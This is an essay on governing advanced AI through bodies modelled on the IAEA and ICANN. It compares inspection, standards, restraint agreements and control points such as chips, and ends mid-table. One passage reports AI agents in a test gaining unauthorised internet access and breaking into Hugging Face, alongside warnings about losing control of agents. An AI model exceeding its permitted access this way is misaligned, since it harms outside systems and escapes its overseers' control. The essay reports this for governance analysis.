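# The IAEA and ICANN as Models for Governing Advanced AI, and What Each Leaves to National Democracies

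## What the IAEA and ICANN are, and why they are proposed as models for AI

Politicians, scholars and AI companies have proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) as models for an international body on advanced artificial intelligence. The IAEA is a treaty organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. ICANN is a private non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's names and number blocks. AI has no global counterpart to either. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risk, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to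 The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

### The two institutions

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA on 8 December 1953, in a speech to the UN General Assembly titled "Atoms for Peace". In October 1956, 81 nations unanimously approved its Statute, and the IAEA dates its official birth to 29 July 1957, when Eisenhower ratified the Statute for the United States. Its mission is to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its own assistance does not further any military purpose. The second task grew into safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting and inspections for nuclear material. States accept safeguards by signing an agreement with the agency, and since 1970 the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has obliged its members without nuclear weapons to sign one. The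 IAEA says safeguards aim to deter the spread of weapons by detecting misuse early. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency cannot punish violators itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that inspectors' findings go to the agency's Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, and that only the Council can impose sanctions or take military action.

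ICANN coordinates the system that matches internet names, such as www.icann.org, to the numbers computers use to find one another, such as 192.0.34.163. The match has to be the same everywhere in the world. In 1998 the US government announced in a policy paper that it wanted a new non-profit to administer policy for the naming system. Private parties responded by incorporating ICANN in California that September, and in November the Commerce Department signed a memorandum with it on moving the system into private hands, according to *Brief history of the IANA functions* by the NRO, which represents the regional registries of internet numbers. US stewardship ended in October 2016. ICANN relies on others to run the system. It signs contracts with registries, the firms that keep the master list for an ending such as .com, and accredits registrars, the firms that sell names to the public. It also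 coordinates the root zone, the list at the top of the system that holds the location of every ending, including more than 1,200 generic ones. Under what ICANN calls the multistakeholder model, companies, engineers, civil society, individual users and governments all take part in making its policies, and no one group can make decisions alone.

The main difference is that the IAEA inspects states under treaties, while ICANN coordinates a technical system, the internet's address book, through contracts with companies. The IAEA needs inspections because a government that wants a bomb gains by hiding its work. Network operators largely follow ICANN's basic rules without being policed, since an operator that used its own version of the address book would mostly cut its customers off from everyone else. AI may well involve both situations. A common form for reporting AI accidents resembles the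 address book, because everyone who uses it benefits when others use it too. A promise to develop AI more slowly resembles a promise not to build a bomb, because a party could gain by secretly breaking it.

### Why AI invites the comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these models change, a rule for frontier AI needs a test for which models it covers. One possible test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve the model's outputs, and each adjustment requires additions and multiplications on specialised chips. Regulators are interested in compute because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, buy and house, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate.

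Researchers looking for a precedent for governing AI usually turn to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Researchers compare the two because both technologies can do great good and great harm, the harm could reach whole societies, and the competition for leadership in AI resembles the Cold War arms race. Some also compare advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to build a nuclear weapon. Politicians make the comparison too. In September 2026, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

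Critics say the two technologies are too different to compare. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about how large the risks are, and nobody knows how quickly or in what direction the technology will develop. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still valuable, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This is a good reason to study the IAEA but a weaker reason to copy it. Anyone who wants to give an AI agency one of the IAEA's powers still has to show that the conditions that made that power work also exist for AI.

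The critics' point about private companies is also the best reason to look at ICANN. Firms and engineers build and operate most of the internet, and ICANN gives them a direct part in making policy, whereas a treaty organisation would reach them only through their governments. ICANN's fact sheet *The Multistakeholder Model* (2024) credits this arrangement with keeping internet bodies accountable to the global public and describes the participants as having "equal say". ICANN wrote the sheet for a United Nations review of internet governance, and it reads as advocacy. Still, the wish to include more than governments is widespread. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reported Guterres as saying that a summit on AI must involve governments, companies, scientists and civil society.

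ICANN's mission covers only technical coordination. It excludes website content, spam, data protection and the rules for financial transactions. For AI, ICANN's experience is therefore good evidence about how companies and governments can keep a shared technical system working, but it offers much less evidence about whether a similar body could stop a member from doing something profitable and dangerous.

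### The case for an international body

One argument is that AI can cause harm far from its developer. In the summer of 2026, during a test that OpenAI had set up, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Nobody had asked the agents to attack it. Agents with internet access can reach servers in other countries just as easily, and the people who depend on those servers have no vote where the developer is based and often no claim under its law. The damage in this case was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that a more capable group of agents could within six to twelve months take over much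 of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of a competing firm, but the view that AI risks cross borders has wide support. At a summit in Britain in 2023, more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", according to Wasil and colleagues.

Another argument is that a developer that slows down alone to make its models safer loses customers and influence, while the danger from its competitors' models remains. Amodei calls the result a race to the bottom. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for others, but he thinks companies, and then governments, have to coordinate limits on the pace of progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower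 pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distanced his company from the idea four days later. If only some competitors agree to slow down, the others can catch up, and the same is true of countries.

How much enforcement an agreement to slow AI development needs depends on what the rival developers want. Suppose each of two developers would most like to press ahead while the other slows, would next prefer that both slow, then that both press ahead, and would least like to slow alone. Each then does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred to slow together. Promises and inspections cannot change this unless someone also penalizes cheating. Now suppose each developer fears the technology so much that it would rather both slow than win. Each will then hold back as long as it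 can be sure the other will too, so reliable inspection may be enough. The laboratories' statements in September 2026 fit the second case, but developers in the first case would also have reason to make them, so whoever designs the agreement cannot safely assume that inspection will be enough.

Both cases need verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification as a foundation. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose companies such a body would inspect, told the United Nations in September 2026 that countries need common standards and the means to verify compliance,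 according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). Agreement on safety research alone might not make an AI race less dangerous. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the risk, because developers respond by releasing less mature systems sooner. In the same model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

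The remaining argument is about who decides. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's dialogue on AI, said in an interview that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026). A few companies, and the two governments that can regulate them, therefore decide how fast the technology advances and what risks everyone else will bear. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", and pointed to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because their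 makers have to answer for them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His examples support national action at least as much as international action, because aircraft and medicines are licensed mostly by national regulators.

Even if nearly all frontier developers are in two countries, those governments could not easily replace a new international organisation with national laws alone. Each has the same reason to hold back as a company does, because strict rules at home appear to help the rival abroad. They would need at least an agreement with each other and a way to check compliance. The case for including other countries rests more on fairness and the spread of harm than on the race itself. Guterres calls national action "essential" and global coordination "indispensable", AsiaOne reported. The Express Tribune carried a news agency's blunter view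 that international regulation looks like "little more than a pipe dream" while the two powers compete.

### Sovereignty, delegation and voters

An international body can do only what somebody has authorised it to do. Sovereignty is a state's legal right to govern its own territory without outside command. A sovereign state can still make commitments, and it exercises its sovereignty when it signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement includes a delegation, which is a grant of authority to an international body to decide, inspect or act on the state's behalf. Delegations differ greatly in size; for example, a state that lets inspectors count its nuclear fuel delegates much less authority than one that lets an outside board decide whether it may build a reactor.

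Democratic control is the ability of a country's voters, through elected institutions and courts, to set, review and reverse the rules that bind them. A country can keep its full sovereignty while its voters have little say, for instance if ministers settle an AI agreement in private and parliament never debates it. Democratic control can also survive considerable delegation, if parliament approved the terms, courts can review how officials apply them and a later government can withdraw. ICANN poses a different problem because it exercises its authority over domain names through private contracts, and a voter who dislikes one of its policies can press a government that is only one participant among many.

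Voters in different countries also start with different amounts of influence over frontier AI. An American can try to change how the United States regulates OpenAI by voting for a different Congress. An Estonian or a Salvadoran cannot, so a seat for their country in an international body could give them more influence. The same body might reduce the American's influence, because a later Congress would find it harder to change a rule that other countries had also agreed to.

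Anyone who has to design such a body, or vote on joining one, must therefore decide which tasks need a global body and whether voters could still control AI in their own country if one existed. They would start with what the body is for and what it could measure and control. They would then choose between a treaty organisation and a private body, and decide how it would inspect and what would happen after a breach. Before settling which countries should join first, they would need to ensure democratic control through protections in the treaty and in national law.

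## Deciding what the body is for

The purpose of an international AI body determines which powers it needs and which countries have to join. A body that summarises research needs good scientists, and governments lose little by supporting it. Stopping companies from training dangerous models requires inspectors, a way to penalise violations and the consent of both the United States and China. People have used "an IAEA for AI" to describe bodies with very different powers, so anyone judging a proposal has to look first at the proposed body's functions.

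### The functions on offer

Most proposals combine some of seven functions. The IAEA performs nearly all of them to some degree, while ICANN mainly sets and applies rules for internet names.

| Function | What it involves | IAEA | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Experts assess what a technology can do and how dangerous it is | In part: convenes experts and publishes technical reports | In part: expert committees advise on the security of the naming system |
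| Standards | Members agree on common rules or technical norms | Yes: nuclear safety standards, which mostly guide national regulators | Yes: naming policies, which bind registries and registrars by contract |
| Certification | The body declares that a country, firm or product meets a standard | Little: national regulators license reactors | Yes: accredits registrars |
| Inspection | The body checks for itself whether members follow the rules | Yes: safeguards | Limited: audits registries and registrars for breach of contract |
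| Joint research | Members pool money, staff or equipment | Yes: runs laboratories and coordinates research projects | Very little |
| Sharing of benefits | Members without the technology get help to use it | Yes: technical assistance and a reserve of reactor fuel | Little: training and small grants |
| Emergency response | The body passes on warnings and organises help | Yes: relays notice of nuclear accidents | Limited: keeps back-up operators ready in case a registry fails |

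The IAEA helps countries that accept its inspectors with reactors, medicine and farming, which gives countries with no interest in weapons a reason to take part. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits this combination of inspection and assistance with building trust, and recommends that designers of an AI regime draw on it and on the IAEA's experience with emergencies.

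Several of the functions already have an AI version. The UN's scientific panel published its first thematic brief in September 2026, on the break-in at Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. Global Issues reported that all three occurred together in a real system that summer. Also in September, American and Chinese officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026). On standards, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to make companies' safety practices compatible across organisations and countries. AI still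 has no international inspectorate, which is the function governments would find hardest to accept.

Whether governments need to accept foreign inspectors depends on their aim. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) matches eight functions to four aims: spreading useful technology, harmonising national rules, making development safe, and managing rivalry between states. It concludes that a body meant to harmonise rules has to set standards and help countries apply them, but does not have to monitor compliance or control inputs such as chips. It finds a definite need for monitoring and control only where states are rivals, and answers "maybe" for safe development. A government that only wants its companies to face similar rules abroad therefore has no reason to let in foreign inspectors.

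### Coordination and restraint

Only some agreements need inspectors. Suppose two network operators each choose between two address books for the internet. If both use the same one, each gets 3 points. If they choose different ones, their customers cannot reach each other and each gets 0. Once both use the same book, an operator that switches alone drops from 3 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch and nobody has to inspect or punish them. Each only needs to know which book the other will use, and ICANN solves that problem for internet names.

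The operators can still disagree about which address book to use. Suppose the first book gives one operator 4 points and the other 2, and the second does the reverse. Each operator will lobby for the book it prefers, but would rather accept 2 points than get 0 because they used different books. Disputes in a coordination body are therefore mostly about who writes the shared rule, and a fair procedure for writing it does more good than a team of inspectors.

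Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each gains a point by breaking it.

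A penalty can change this. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors detect a developer that races in secret, and let *F* be the penalty, measured in the same points. A developer that cheats while the other holds back can expect 4 − *pF* points, compared with 3 if it also holds back, so restraint holds only if *pF* is greater than 1. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2 points, and with a 10 per cent chance it has to exceed 10. No penalty is large enough if inspectors never detect cheating, and even certain detection won't deter it if nobody acts on the findings.

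The penalty can come from B's response rather than from a court. If B discovers the cheating early enough to catch up, B can start racing too, and A ends with 2 points instead of 4. With this penalty of 2 points, A does better by holding back as long as the chance of such early detection is above one half. If B finds out too late to catch up, A avoids the penalty. Losing benefits can also serve as a penalty. A member that receives chips or services worth 2 points, and would lose them after a violation, has 2 points at stake.

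The number 1 in the condition is the gain from cheating, 4 minus 3. If a lone racer could get 13 points, *p* × *F* would have to exceed 10. Nobody can measure these quantities for AI, but the gain could be very large if developers expect the first highly capable system to keep its owner permanently ahead. A penalty that deters cheating on a trade rule might then fail to deter cheating on an AI treaty.

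IAEA safeguards are only part of the solution to the problem of restraint. In terms of the example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines what counts as racing, and inspectors raise *p*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this division of work as a precedent for AI. Most of *F* depends on the Security Council and on what individual governments are willing to do. An IAEA for AI would therefore also need an agreed rule to inspect against and somebody to act on what the inspectors find.

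Many AI tasks involve problems of both coordination and restraint. Reporting AI incidents requires coordination to agree on a common form and restraint to fill it in honestly, since a company that admits a serious incident may lose customers while a rival that hides one does not. A body that designed an excellent form but could not find unreported incidents would receive reports mostly from the more conscientious companies.

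### What the main proposals would do

In 2023 Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed proposals for new international AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by function: scientific consensus, political consensus and norms, policy coordination, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the IAEA was one of the most frequent examples of the enforcement model. Maas and Villalobos were right to separate scientific from political consensus, because governments can agree that an AI model is dangerous and still disagree about whether to forbid it. Their review records what people have proposed, so an institutional model's popularity in it is not evidence that the model would work.

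Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. The Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on advanced AI, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change. The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI for countries that lack it. The AI Safety Project would gather researchers to work on making models safe.

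"International Institutions for Advanced AI" acknowledges difficulties with the bodies it proposes. The commission would need research to draw on, but research on the risks of advanced AI was still thin in 2023. By comparison, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers for the climate panel's most recent assessment. Broad membership would make the commission more legitimate but could make agreement harder. The Collaborative has a worse problem, because an AI system that could defend countries against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous itself if it spread. The Safety Project might not get access to the companies' models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that most need them.

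*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would apply agreed minimum standards to firms, and the organisation would judge whether each country's regulation was good enough. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Civil aviation offers a precedent, since states keep out flights from places that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified.

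Sanctions are often weak because each country usually prefers to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the trade bans into their own law in order to be certified, so that a government that failed to punish others would lose its own access to the market. The plan would also protect trade secrets, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter laboratories. But losing trade would hurt a small country far more than the United States or China, which have large home markets and supply AI that other countries depend on. The plan also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so a government could continue a forbidden project by moving it into a military programme.

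Other proposals stay closer to the IAEA. In 2021 Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to help spread the benefits of AI and contain its use as a weapon. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a fuller version with four institutions. National rules would cover the largest training runs. An International AI Agency would develop common safeguards, monitor companies and data centres, and promote access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with those safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with private companies.

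Belfield's chips agreement adds a rule and a penalty, which an inspectorate alone lacks. Critics call software too intangible to inspect, but Belfield replies that inspectors can monitor the training, which takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. The argument assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing, and Belfield concedes that the plan would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed this. The joint project may be safer than several competing ones, as Belfield argues, but to China a US-led project would look like developer A racing while an agency asks everyone else to hold back.

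The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, went further in 2025 with a draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and verify compliance by tracking chips and monitoring their use. This is a pure restraint agreement with very high stakes. It would also need the widest agreement about the facts, since a government that thinks superintelligence is far off or harmless would see only the drawbacks.

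OpenAI has cited the IAEA as a model for several different bodies. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an authority over every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Individual countries would still decide matters such as what an AI may say, and less capable models would be exempt from licences and audits.

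In February 2026, Altman said at a summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like an IAEA", especially one able to respond quickly to events (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). By May, OpenAI supported a US-led body with China as a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary.

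In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) noted that Altman cited aviation safety and financial standards as models alongside the IAEA, and called enforcement "the open question". According to InternetUA's *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (2026), countries would join by accepting common rules, their companies would undergo regular checks, and access to the most powerful models would depend on compliance. Losing that access is the kind of penalty described above. It would work on countries that want American models and cannot build their own, but it would give the forum little leverage over China. The arrangement would also suit the companies that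 sell the models.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that countries need compatible ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Twelve days later, OpenAI asked for less. It proposed global technical standards that "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law. The standards could cover how to measure AI's role in AI research, which automated research needs immediate human review, and how to classify incidents.

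Common definitions of this kind are useful, and OpenAI was also asking Congress for binding rules at the time. But a developer that gains by automating its research faster than its rivals will not stop because there is a standard for measuring the speed. Unless governments make them binding, the September 2026 standards only help developers coordinate, while the authority proposed in 2023 would have had powers to restrain them. The table compares the main proposals.

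| Proposal | Function | What it regulates | Powers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus | Nothing | Publishes assessments | Governments, with independent experts |
| Ho and colleagues: Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards, help with applying them, perhaps inspection | Advanced AI that poses global risks | Sets standards; may monitor compliance | Governments, possibly with companies and civil society |
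| Ho and colleagues: Frontier AI Collaborative | Sharing of benefits | Access to its own technology | Develops, buys and distributes AI | Governments and companies in partnership |
| Ho and colleagues: AI Safety Project | Joint research | Nothing | Funds research and provides computing | Researchers and engineers, perhaps working with industry |
| Trager and colleagues: International AI Organization | Standards and certification | Countries' regulation of civilian AI | Grants certificates, which members enforce through trade | States, with technical experts and civil society on the board |
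| Belfield: International AI Agency | Standards, inspection, sharing of benefits | Frontier developers and data centres | Monitors and audits | States, starting from the existing network of AI safety institutes |
| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Restraint | Trade in the most advanced chips | Members refuse chips to countries that break safeguards | States |
| Belfield: allied partnership | Joint development | Its members' own frontier training | Trains models under common security | The United States, allies and companies |
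| Machine Intelligence Research Institute: draft treaty | Restraint and inspection | Large training runs and some AI research | Prohibits work towards superintelligence; tracks chips | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| OpenAI, 2023: international authority | Inspection and restraint | Projects above a threshold | Inspects, requires audits, restricts deployment | Not specified |
| Altman, July 2026: forum | Standards, risk analysis, sharing of benefits | Frontier developers in member countries | Checks companies; ties access to compliance | US-led, with governments and independent experts |

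The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom Guterres had appointed, considered an agency and decided against recommending one. In its final report in September 2024, it proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for standards, and help for countries with little AI capacity. It preferred a light structure that would fill the gaps between existing efforts, but thought member states might need a stronger institution, able to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

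This sequence was reasonable in 2024, when governments had little shared evidence and no agreed rule for an inspector to check. The advisers' condition looks closer to being met now that AI agents have broken into a real company's systems and Guterres wants independent oversight. But the advisers did not say how serious or concentrated the risks would have to be, so governments can always argue that the condition has not been met.

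Singapore has suggested a middle way. In September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN to consider a framework convention, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions but leaves most detailed rules for later. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he also wanted an institution with some functions of the IAEA and of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards. He thought it was too late to call for a halt. A framework convention is easier to sign than a ban because it restrains nobody at first, so its effect would depend on the later rules.

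### One body or several

A single agency could perform most of these functions, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a single agency with a set of separate institutions, drawing on the history of other international regimes. A central body has more political weight and costs less to take part in, which matters to a small country that cannot send experts to a dozen organisations. It can also prevent forum shopping, or taking a matter to whichever institution is likely to give the most convenient answer.

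However, a central body may be slow to change, and strict rules may keep important countries out of it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could be valuable for a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. The concern about speed has grown since then. International bodies often take years to agree on a standard, while Ho and colleagues reported that one year's frontier models were outdated and widely available the next.

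Several institutions are more likely than one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", in which institutions deal with different parts of the problem and partly overlap. Many of the writers Hatz reviewed also reject copying any one existing organisation. Some point out that governments shared the shock of Hiroshima but have no comparable agreement about AI. Belfield disagrees, arguing that the leading states already treat frontier AI as a possible threat to national security and that tests of new models will supply more evidence.

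Events in 2026 fit the Carnegie prediction. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes three simultaneous efforts: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN discussions among all members. Garekar reported, for example, that over 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in September calling for binding international oversight of frontier models.

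Coordination needs one shared rule for each subject, but different organisations can set the rules for different subjects. One group can agree on a format for incident reports while another agrees on how to label AI-generated images. Overlap is much more harmful when the goal is restraint. If one agreement limits large training runs and another allows them, a developer can move to the country with the looser rule and face little penalty for leaving the stricter one. Every country with frontier developers, or with the computing power to attract them, therefore needs the same limit or an equally strict one.

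There are also good reasons to keep some functions apart. Scientists who assess risks should not have to negotiate with governments that their findings might embarrass, and Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the experts and the politicians. An emergency channel between two governments has to work within hours, which is easier without a hundred other members involved. Combining inspection with sharing benefits is more defensible, because the benefits attract members and the agency can punish violators by withdrawing them. But the combination also gives the agency a reason to go easy on members whose projects it supports, and requires it to distribute a technology whose misuse it exists to prevent.

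A single restraint agreement among the countries that matter, with separate bodies for science and technical standards, therefore seems better than one large agency. However, countries with few officials will struggle to follow all of these bodies, and a danger may fall outside every body's mandate. A small common secretariat could reduce both problems without giving any one body control over the rest. Belfield similarly suggests a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits, because each host government now has to organise the work afresh.

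### Signs of a badly chosen purpose

A mismatch between the danger a proposal describes and the powers it grants is the easiest mistake to recognise. If its supporters warn that competition is forcing companies to take reckless risks, voluntary standards are the wrong remedy, because they help companies coordinate but do not restrain them. The opposite mistake is to demand inspectors for a task that countries would perform willingly. Every developer benefits from a common format for test results, for example, so a power to search data centres would only give governments a reason to stay away.

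Inspection without a rule is another warning sign. Inspectors can report that a company trained a very large model, but they cannot call it a violation until governments have agreed on what they forbid. If a proposal leaves that decision to the agency, states must accept inspection before they know its purpose. Few legislatures should agree to this, because it delegates the most important political decision to an organisation that voters cannot remove.

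A purpose can also be too broad. Billions of people use AI, so a mandate to make it "safe and beneficial" could extend to jobs, copyright, schoolwork and political speech. Democracies reasonably differ on these subjects, and each one the body takes up gives another group of countries a reason to oppose it. OpenAI's 2023 proposal, whatever its other faults, was right to confine the international authority to the gravest risks and let each country decide what an AI may say. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that the industry could capture an international body. A vague purpose makes that easier because companies can steer the work towards the issues that trouble them least.

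Designers should be equally wary of tying the body's purpose to one year's technology. A treaty against "models like the most advanced ones of 2026" would soon cover ordinary products and might miss a dangerous system built in a new way. It is safer to name the harm, such as an AI system that its developers can no longer stop, and to let members revise the technical test.

Finally, the founders should be able to say in advance what would count as failure. If the purpose is "No member trains a model above the agreed limit without the others finding out," a parliament can check after five years whether the body has achieved it. "Promoting responsible AI" is too vague to check this way, because the body could cite an activity as minor as holding a conference as success.

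## Finding something the body can measure and control

To check a limit on AI training, an international body needs something it can measure. Governments often cannot observe a dangerous activity directly, so they look for a control point, a scarce thing that the activity requires and that a regulator can therefore measure or withhold. The IAEA's control point is fissile material, and ICANN's is the root zone, the master list of internet address endings such as .com. Most proposals for AI use advanced chips, or the amount of computing that developers do with them.

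### Fissile material

A control point should be scarce, so that a regulator has few owners to watch. Inspectors should be able to detect it even if somebody hides it. It should be hard to replace, or cheats will use something else. It should also be closely connected to the danger. Steel would fail this last test for nuclear weapons, because shipyards and saucepan factories need it as well as bomb makers.

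Fissile material passes all four tests. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. Separating it is so difficult and expensive that enrichment is the main barrier to making uranium for weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. The materials are also hard to hide. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out that they have unique signatures and that routine inspections can detect even the tiniest traces.

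The agency still has to decide how much missing material matters. It uses the "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of metal at 90 per cent enrichment. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further.

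Inspectors also need to know how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for either material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to come more often for material that could be converted faster.

A bomb can require less than a significant quantity of nuclear material, although people often describe that quantity as the minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the NRDC, an American environmental group, to cut the figures for weapons-usable material to about an eighth, or 1 kg for plutonium. Halving the plutonium figure would mean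 inspecting about twice as often, and Moore calls the agency chronically underfunded, so its members treat any change as a political matter. Governments therefore have to negotiate a number even for a physical control point. But the number can last. The uranium figures are the same as in the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980.

### The root zone

The root zone is a small public file that anyone can copy, so it is not scarce. ICANN has influence over it because almost everyone uses the same copy.

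When someone types www.example.com, the computer sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by the internet provider, which looks up the matching number. If the resolver has no stored answers, it queries a root server for the location of the .com servers, then queries those for the location of example.com. Resolver software comes with the addresses of the official root servers, but an operator can replace them in a few minutes. Since the 1990s, several groups have run alternative roots that offer extra domain endings.

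Few people use alternative roots, which add domain endings that the official root doesn't list. People who use the official root can't reach sites under those endings, so few companies buy names there, and users have little reason to switch. Two competing roots could also assign the same ending to different firms, so an email could reach the wrong company depending on the sender's provider.

ICANN can therefore decide which endings enter the list and attach contract terms to the generic ones. But this gives it little power to prevent harm, because a fraudulent site that loses its name keeps its server and can register another. ICANN is also limited in how it can use the list. If it deleted a country's ending during a dispute, operators who still wanted to reach that country could switch to a copy of the list that included it.

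An AI body could control a shared register in the same way, for example one that lets websites recognise AI agents and find out who operates them. Developers would join because websites trusted the register. But a developer that wants to train a forbidden model in secret does not need to be on a register, so preventing such training requires control over something the developer does need, as a nuclear weapons programme needs uranium.

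### The candidates for AI

The table compares five things that a body could measure or control.

| Candidate | Scarce? | Detectable? | Hard to replace? | Connected to the danger? |
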